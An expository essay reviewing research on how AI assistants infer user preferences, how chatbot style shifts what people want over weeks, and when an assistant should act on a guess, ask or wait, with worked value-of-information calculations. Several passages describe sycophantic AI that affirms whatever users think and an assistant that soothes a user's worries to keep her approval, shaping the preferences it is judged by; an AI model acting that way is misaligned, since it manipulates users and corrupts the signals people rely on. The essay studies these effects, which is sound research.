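A single conversation with a chatbot can shift people's stated values, but apparently not for long. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas. For the second, some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything, while the others read a fixed AI-written text. Those who had a conversation then gave more weight to personal aims such as achievement, relative to social ones. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, but it was close to zero by the third dilemma. An assistant that measured a user's values right after such a conversation would record its own temporary effect as part of her stable preferences.

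Three longer studies also asked people what they wanted before and after weeks of use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking, and had British adults talk to one version every weekday. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI and assigned people to daily conversations with ChatGPT on personal, non-personal or open topics. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI, which affirmed whatever users thought, with neutral and challenging versions and with no AI.

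| Study | Length and size | Change in what people wanted | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, 2,028 people | Wish for future AI companionship 5.8 points higher out of 100 with relationship-seeking than with relationship-avoiding AI | Emotional and social health |
| Shi and colleagues | 28 days, 981 people | Share choosing AI for personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% with personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% with open ones | The same share with non-personal topics (20.2% to 19.0%) |
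| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks, 1,364 people | Gap between AI and close others as sources of advice 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with sycophantic than with neutral AI | Time spent with others, intellectual humility, feeling understood by other people |

In Kirk and colleagues' study, people came to want relationship-seeking AI more while enjoying it less. Its lead in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. An assistant that learned from early ratings would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy this style later. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the study found no effect on their wish for companionship a month later. Letting the model remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

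Shi and colleagues' month-long result is less secure, because they enrolled 2,539 people and analyzed only 981. Before the conversations began, 31.6% of the personal group already chose AI for personal issues, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment rarely produces a gap that large in groups of a few hundred, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. The researchers adjusted for people's initial choice, but that can't correct for every difference between the people who stayed in each group.

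Shi and colleagues also ran experiments in which 944 people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterward, 70% of those who had talked to the AI chose AI for next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Most of this difference came from people who became less likely to choose AI after talking to a human. The share choosing AI in that group fell from 62%, while the counts in the paper imply that it rose only from 68% in the group that talked to the AI. They nevertheless present the result as evidence that using AI leads people to use it more.

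Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how inclined they were to turn to the particular AI they had been using. Even people whose preferences stayed the same would rate an assistant higher if it made them feel better understood, so the smaller gap may reflect a more appealing assistant rather than a change in preferences. Lower satisfaction with real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) is harder to explain that way.

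None of these chatbot studies tests the whole loop from the three-round example, because the researchers chose how the AI behaved instead of basing its behavior on an estimate of each user's preferences. The results make it plausible that an assistant's style can modestly change what people want over a few weeks. They don't show that when an assistant acts on a mistaken guess about someone, the guess comes true.

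### Which preference should count?

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. Alice has clearly stated two conflicting preferences, and observing her for longer won't settle which one the assistant should follow.

The argument for following Alice's present preferences is that the present Alice is the one who will eat the meal, and people are entitled to change their minds. But an assistant can help shape the preferences of the person whose approval it then receives. If it spent months soothing Alice's worries about her health because that kept her satisfied, it is partly responsible for her request for a burger.

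On another view, the preferences that count are those Alice would endorse on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes this one of several conditions on how AI may influence the way preferences develop. The condition allows good influence, such as a teacher giving a student a taste for mathematics, and rules out changes Alice would reject if she thought about them. But somebody has to decide what counts as proper reflection, and a system that asks the questions can steer the answers. Kanwal and Tran themselves describe asking people for their preferences as an intervention that helps form those preferences.

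*One-step hypothetical preferences*, a blog post on inferring human values, tries to limit this problem by considering only a person's first reaction to a short question. A commenter objected that someone might answer an unfamiliar question at random and later find reasons to stick to the answer. The author replied that an AI would estimate most of these reactions without asking. That avoids changing the person, but it means that any account of her reflective preferences depends on the AI's guess.

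Reflection also gives an odd result for the evening user, who would sincerely endorse short answers after three rounds. A fairer test would be to tell her that she had received short answers on 60 evenings because of a few lucky picks, and then ask again. She might still endorse them, since a taste isn't necessarily worse for having started by accident.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems follow norms suited to their social role, rather than treat anyone's preferences as the final target. In their view, the people affected should negotiate and agree on these norms. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant might remind Alice of her earlier request, check that she means it, and order the burger. Norms can also forbid a means of influence, such as flattery, even if the user would later be happy with the result.

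The main objection is that people disagree about norms too. Some would say that a good assistant refuses the burger because Alice asked it to, while others would say that refusing is insulting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that these standards are contested, which is why they want negotiation. But an agreement that satisfies most people could still be wrong for Alice. Norms seem more useful for deciding how an assistant may influence people than for deciding what a particular user should eat.

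### Telling influence from ordinary drift

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how a person's preferences would have developed without the system. Nobody can observe both courses for the same person, but a researcher can randomly assign similar people to different treatments and compare the groups.

Suppose three large groups of users start with no preference about length. For 20 evenings, one group gets only short answers, one gets only long answers, and one alternates between the two. Each answer has the same effect as in the three-round example. Over the same period, everyone starts reading on their phones, which moves them all 0.5 toward short answers. At the end, the groups' chances of picking a short answer are .82, .38 and .62, respectively. The alternating group's shift from .50 to .62 is ordinary drift, and the assistant caused the differences between the groups.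 A company that gave everyone short answers would see only the rise to .82 and couldn't tell how much of it was drift.

Large platforms can run such experiments easily. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one in which Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each and showed each group more of one category for five weeks. Netflix ran it to measure how recommendations affect viewing, but a platform could use the same design to test whether tastes remain different after recommendations return to normal.

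The comparison group determines what a study can show. Kirk and colleagues mainly compare two styles of AI, and that comparison can't show how either differs from using no AI. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), one group used AI for social and emotional purposes every day and the other used it as usual, so the study compares more use with less.

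Group averages also don't show which individuals the system influenced. A researcher could switch one user's default length every two weeks and compare her choices between periods. That would work for effects that fade quickly, but a lasting effect from the first period would carry over into the next and make the comparison less reliable.

Researchers also need a measurement that the system doesn't control. After the bedtime campaign, the two groups of users were watching different feeds, so their viewing couldn't show whether their tastes differed. Offering both groups the same videos would have been a better test. A later survey helps separate a passing effect from a lasting one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with the companion app Replika to people who played word games, and surveyed them again four weeks after the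 final interview.

An experiment can reveal a system's influence only after some people have been exposed to the system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes predicting, before a recommender is released, how it would change its users' preferences, and penalizing changes outside a range that the designers consider safe. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty stayed much closer to that range. With real people, the designers could check the predictions only against behavior, not against what people want.

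## When should a system act on a guess, ask, or wait?

After a user asks for short, blunt answers on three evenings, an assistant has to decide whether to make bluntness her default, ask her, or wait for more evidence. It can't run an experiment on each user before the next reply, so the choice depends on how likely its guess about her preference is to be right and how bad a mistake would be.

### What three evenings are worth

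Suppose lasting differences between people account for 27% of the variance in how blunt a reply they want in a single conversation. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* reports about this share for personality scores from Reddit posts, though most of it may be an artifact. Set the average user at 0 and the standard deviation of single conversations at 1. Before the assistant has seen any of the user's conversations, her lasting level has a variance of .27, and states and noise add .73 to each conversation. Her three conversations average 1, so she has wanted replies one standard deviation blunter than average.

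If the conversations are independent, their departures partly cancel, which leaves a variance of .73/3, or .243. The assistant should then give her average a weight of

.27 / (.27 + .243) = .53

Its best estimate of her lasting level is therefore .53, about halfway between her average and everyone else's. The remaining variance is (1 − .53) × .27, or .128, so the standard deviation is .36. The estimate is 1.47 standard deviations above zero (.53/.36). On a bell curve, that gives a 93% chance that she is lastingly blunter than average.

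Three tired evenings in a row are not independent. If she was in exactly the same state each time and the noise was negligible, the three conversations count as one observation. The weight and the estimate both fall to .27/(.27 + .73) = .27. The remaining standard deviation is √(.73 × .27) = .44, so the estimate is .27/.44 = .61 standard deviations above zero, which gives a probability of only 73%.

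The table repeats the calculation for two other shares. The 4% is the Reddit estimate with its inflation removed, and 50% is close to what Bauditz and colleagues found in everyday reports.

| Share of variance between people | Three independent conversations | Three that count as one |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 72% | 58% |
| 27% | 93% | 73% |
| 50% | 98% | 84% |

These probabilities describe her lasting level, but her next conversation will also reflect a new state and new noise. With a share of 27%, the chance that she will want a blunter reply than average next time is only 71% if the three conversations were independent, and 61% if they count as one. The assistant could therefore be 93% sure that she generally prefers blunter replies than average and still misjudge what she wants on more than one evening in four.

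### The price of a mistake

If the assistant acts on its guess, it should expect to lose the chance of error, p, times the cost of an error, L. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it loses only the cost of the question, c. So it should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose a question takes 1 unit of the user's time and patience. A reply in the wrong tone takes perhaps only 2, because she can easily ask for another. Even with a 39% chance of error, the expected loss from answering is 0.78 units, less than the 1 unit for asking, so the assistant should answer.

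Now suppose the assistant has seen her move spare money into savings after three paydays, and is 93% sure that she would like this to happen automatically every month. An unwanted standing instruction could leave her unable to pay her rent, so we set the loss from that mistake at 500. The expected loss from acting without asking is .07 × 500 = 35, so the assistant should ask. Asking would be worthwhile until it was 99.8% sure.

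The formula would give that confidence after nine independent observations that averaged one standard deviation above the mean. But if differences between people accounted for 4% of the variance instead of 27%, the same nine observations would leave a 5% chance of error. An assistant shouldn't trust a calculated risk of 0.1% when it is this unsure of the inputs. It also needs her permission to move her money, however confident it is in its prediction.

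The rule above is a special case of a more general one, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. The value of a question is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues had language models estimate this value for each candidate question. The models asked the best question if its value outweighed the burden of asking, and otherwise acted. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses nearly the same rule.

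Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although they had tuned the alternatives to each task and the rule needed no tuning. It did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In one series of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.0 against 3.7 for the best alternative at a penalty of .05 per question, but 1.4 against 2.3 at .10. At .20 it scored about −1, while never asking would have scored 0. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The researchers also chose the penalties themselves and applied the same one to every question, although *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites experiments in which the harm from an interruption depended on when it came.

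Waiting is the better choice when delay does little harm and ordinary behavior will soon be informative. Two more independent conversations with the same average would raise the 93% to 98%, but two more tired evenings would hardly change it, so the assistant should wait for a Saturday or a different kind of task. It can keep working in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that carry on with other work until the person replies, and that search for missing information themselves to save her attention for other tasks. The assistant can also use a reply as a test by giving a short answer and offering a longer one. What she does next is evidence of which she prefers, and it takes her almost no effort.

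### What do questions achieve?

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave 388 people five minutes to convey their preferences about online articles, their views on the ethics of stealing bread, or what makes an email address valid. Some wrote a description, while others answered questions from GPT-4, which then predicted each person's judgments of new cases. Its questions led to better predictions than the written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and yes-or-no questions did so in every domain, though not always by a statistically clear margin. People found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less. The questions didn't noticeably shift people's later judgments, which is reassuring because a system can easily influence the preferences it measures. But each method had only 20 to 30 people per domain.

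Models don't automatically ask well. In *PrefDisco* (2025), Li, Bose and colleagues had 21 models answer problems from ten existing tests for simulated users who each wanted a particular style of explanation. The models could ask up to five questions but asked about 1.5 on average. In 29% of the 210 combinations of model and test, the replies models gave after asking questions suited the user less well than generic replies did.

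Models that asked more questions tended to do better, with a correlation of .45. But when the researchers set the number of questions themselves, asking more made replies fit worse on mathematics and science problems and better on social ones. Accuracy on the problems themselves fell from 65.2% to 60.1%, but most of that loss wasn't caused by asking, since accuracy was already 61.8% when models received the user's full preferences in advance.

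In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) had a simple statistical model choose the questions instead. The model first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. If a new user rejects a conversational tone, it raises the estimated probability that she wants formal definitions, then picks the next question that should reveal the most about her whole profile. The researchers scored replies on a scale from 0 for a generic reply to 100 for one based on the user's true profile.

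| Method | Questions | Score across four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the average user's preferences | 0 | 72 to 82 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask | 5 | 55 to 76 |
| Statistical model | 5 | 77 to 87 |

Most of the score comes from knowing what people in general want, and five well-chosen questions add about 5 points. In three of the four tests, the trained language model did worse than asking nothing. Choosing questions adaptively instead of at random saved about one question per user. When each question adds only one point, an assistant should ask only if it has a particular reason to.

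Both of these experiments used simulated users, who may be easier to question than people. *ProCompNav* (2026), a study of a robot looking for a particular object, found that 89% of people's answers to open questions in Korean had three words or fewer, far shorter than the simulated answers. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), however, the improvements found in simulation carried over to real users, who made 10 comparisons between answers about food or 20 between images.

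The form of a question affects how easy it is to answer. The 20 people in the *ProCompNav* study took a median of 2.7 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question and 9.3 seconds to answer an open one, and all of them preferred yes or no. In a second test, 14 of 20 preferred to get their questions in a batch. But in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots, covering every pair of settings took 153 comparisons. At 2.7 seconds each, that would be about seven minutes, and people found it easier to describe in their own words what they wanted changed. A yes-or-no question therefore suits a single doubt about answer length, while an open comment is better when the assistant doesn't yet know what to ask about.

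### Helping someone who is still finding out

A user can't answer a question about something she hasn't tried. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how to help her. In each round, she suggests one of several options, and the helper sees her suggestion but may pick a different one. Only she finds out how rewarding the result was, so the helper has to learn her tastes from what she suggests next.

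The simulated people used five ways of learning, each with four options and 50 rounds. The table shows how much adding a helper changed the number of successes on average.

| How the person chooses | Helper models her learning correctly | Helper assumes she already knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best option so far | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.8 | −2.0 |
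| Takes each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Favors promising options she knows little about | +2.4 | +1.3 |
| Plans her experiments almost perfectly | −0.7 | −1.5 |

In four of the five cases, helping a learner as if she already knew what she liked was worse than not helping her. Chan and colleagues prove that when a helper always picks her most frequent choice, both can settle on an option she happened to like early on and never try the better one. The assistant in the three-round example made the same mistake when it gave the user only the length she had chosen more often.

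The second row is the most surprising. Someone who switches after every failure does badly alone because she keeps abandoning good options. But her next suggestion shows whether she liked the last result, so a helper can do nearly as well as if it saw the rewards directly. An assistant may therefore do better with a user who reacts plainly to each answer than with one who chooses well but whose choices reveal little about what she liked.

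When the helper could either pick an option or let the person pick, the best policy the researchers found was to try the options evenly, then watch what the person chose, then keep to her apparent favorite. An assistant could likewise give new users answers of several lengths before it infers much from their requests. The evidence all comes from simulations in which tastes never change, and some helpers that made wrong assumptions about how the person learns did harm.

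### When answers mislead

When a system asks "Should I always keep my answers short?", the user has to predict her own preferences. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (2003) describe a common error in such predictions, called projection bias: people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they will. Their evidence includes a 1998 experiment in which office workers chose a snack to eat a week later, at a time when they would be hungry. Of those who were hungry when they chose, 78% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who weren't.

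In the model of Loewenstein and colleagues, a forecast lies a fraction α of the way from the true future taste to the present one. The user normally favors long answers by 1 but favors short ones by 1 when tired. Asked on a tired evening about her usual taste, she forecasts that she will favor short answers by −1 + 2α. If α is above .5, she will sincerely ask for all future answers to be short. Her reply comes from the same state as her behavior that evening, so it adds less information than it seems to.

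Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported an "end-of-history illusion" over longer periods in 2013, based on surveys of more than 19,000 people. At every age, people expected to change less in the next ten years than people ten years older said they had changed in the last ten. On average, they would pay $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago today. Part of the gap between expected and reported change could come from people exaggerating how much they have changed. Comparing people's forecasts with later measurements of their own preferences would give better evidence. The survey for *HorizonBench* collected forecasts up to twelve weeks ahead, and its data are public.

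People can also be wrong about what they currently prefer. One participant in the email experiment wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A system is therefore safer asking about tonight's answer, or offering a concrete example to accept or reject, than asking for a general rule.

People sometimes give wrong answers even to questions about the present. *CAPTURE* (2026), which concerns agents whose memory an attacker may have altered, gives a rule for when to ask. An agent that will simply follow the answer should ask only if the burden of asking plus the chance of a wrong answer is less than its chance of error without asking. The burden is measured as a fraction of the harm from one mistake. If a user's answers are wrong 10% of the time, a plausible rate given the kidney study, an assistant that is already 93% sure would do worse by following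 them blindly.

The system can do better by combining the answer with what it already knows. One of the two possible mistakes is also usually worse than the other. Suppose failing to set up a transfer the user wants counts as a loss of 20, because she has to keep making it by hand, while setting up an unwanted one still counts as a loss of 500.

| What the assistant does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
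| Sets up the transfer without asking | .07 × 500 = 35 |
| Does nothing | .93 × 20 = 18.6 |
| Asks, and sets it up only if she agrees | 1 + .007 × 500 + .093 × 20 = 6.4 |

In the last row, .007 is the chance that she doesn't want the transfer but says yes by mistake, and .093 is the chance that she wants it but says no. Asking is clearly best, even though her answer is less reliable than the assistant's guess. If she says yes, the chance of error falls from 7% to 0.8%. The expected loss is still 4, so a second check that shows the amount and date is also worthwhile if she reads it.

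### What should the assistant keep?

The record "prefers short answers" leaves out most of what the assistant would need to use it later. A more useful record would be "asked for short answers to spreadsheet questions on three evenings in one week in March, and mentioned a deadline on the 20th". The argument for storing context comes from the studies of if-then patterns in people. Dates are worth storing too, but the PersonaMem-v3 results suggest that dates alone aren't enough.

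Models don't necessarily use evidence better when they have more of it, either. In *HorizonBench*, models were no more accurate overall when a user had expressed her new preference more often than her old one, and they were less accurate on two of the three sets of histories. It may be better to have a separate program weigh the evidence, as a Kalman filter does, than the language model.

A system should also forget different kinds of record at different rates. It can keep a person's values for years, but it should forget an interest in cruises soon after the trip. The simulated tests of PEARL, which forgets selectively, support this principle but don't show how fast to forget each kind of record.

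Bose and colleagues recommend letting users correct what a system has inferred about them, but they didn't test this. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) studied how people want to control a record of how they like to be questioned, but it followed only three users for three days, which is too little to settle much. Corrections are answers too, so projection bias and slips also affect them. A user who reads that she "prefers short answers" may believe it, and Li, Tamkin and colleagues warn that people can give a model's predictions too much weight. Showing her the three evenings from which the system inferred this preference would make it easier for her to disagree.

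The ask-or-act rule implies that a system should require more evidence before it takes a lasting or irreversible action. Dong and colleagues' agent did this in a simulated test where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess about an animal. Each question carried the same penalty in both tasks, but in the diagnosis task the agent kept asking for several rounds after a method based on confidence alone had stopped. Nobody's money or health was at stake, and a real assistant would have to estimate how bad each mistake would be.

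The assistant could also limit the effect of a wrong guess by proposing a transfer that runs for three months and stops unless the user renews it, instead of a permanent one. She would then decide again on a different day, probably in a different state of mind, after seeing what the transfer does to her account.
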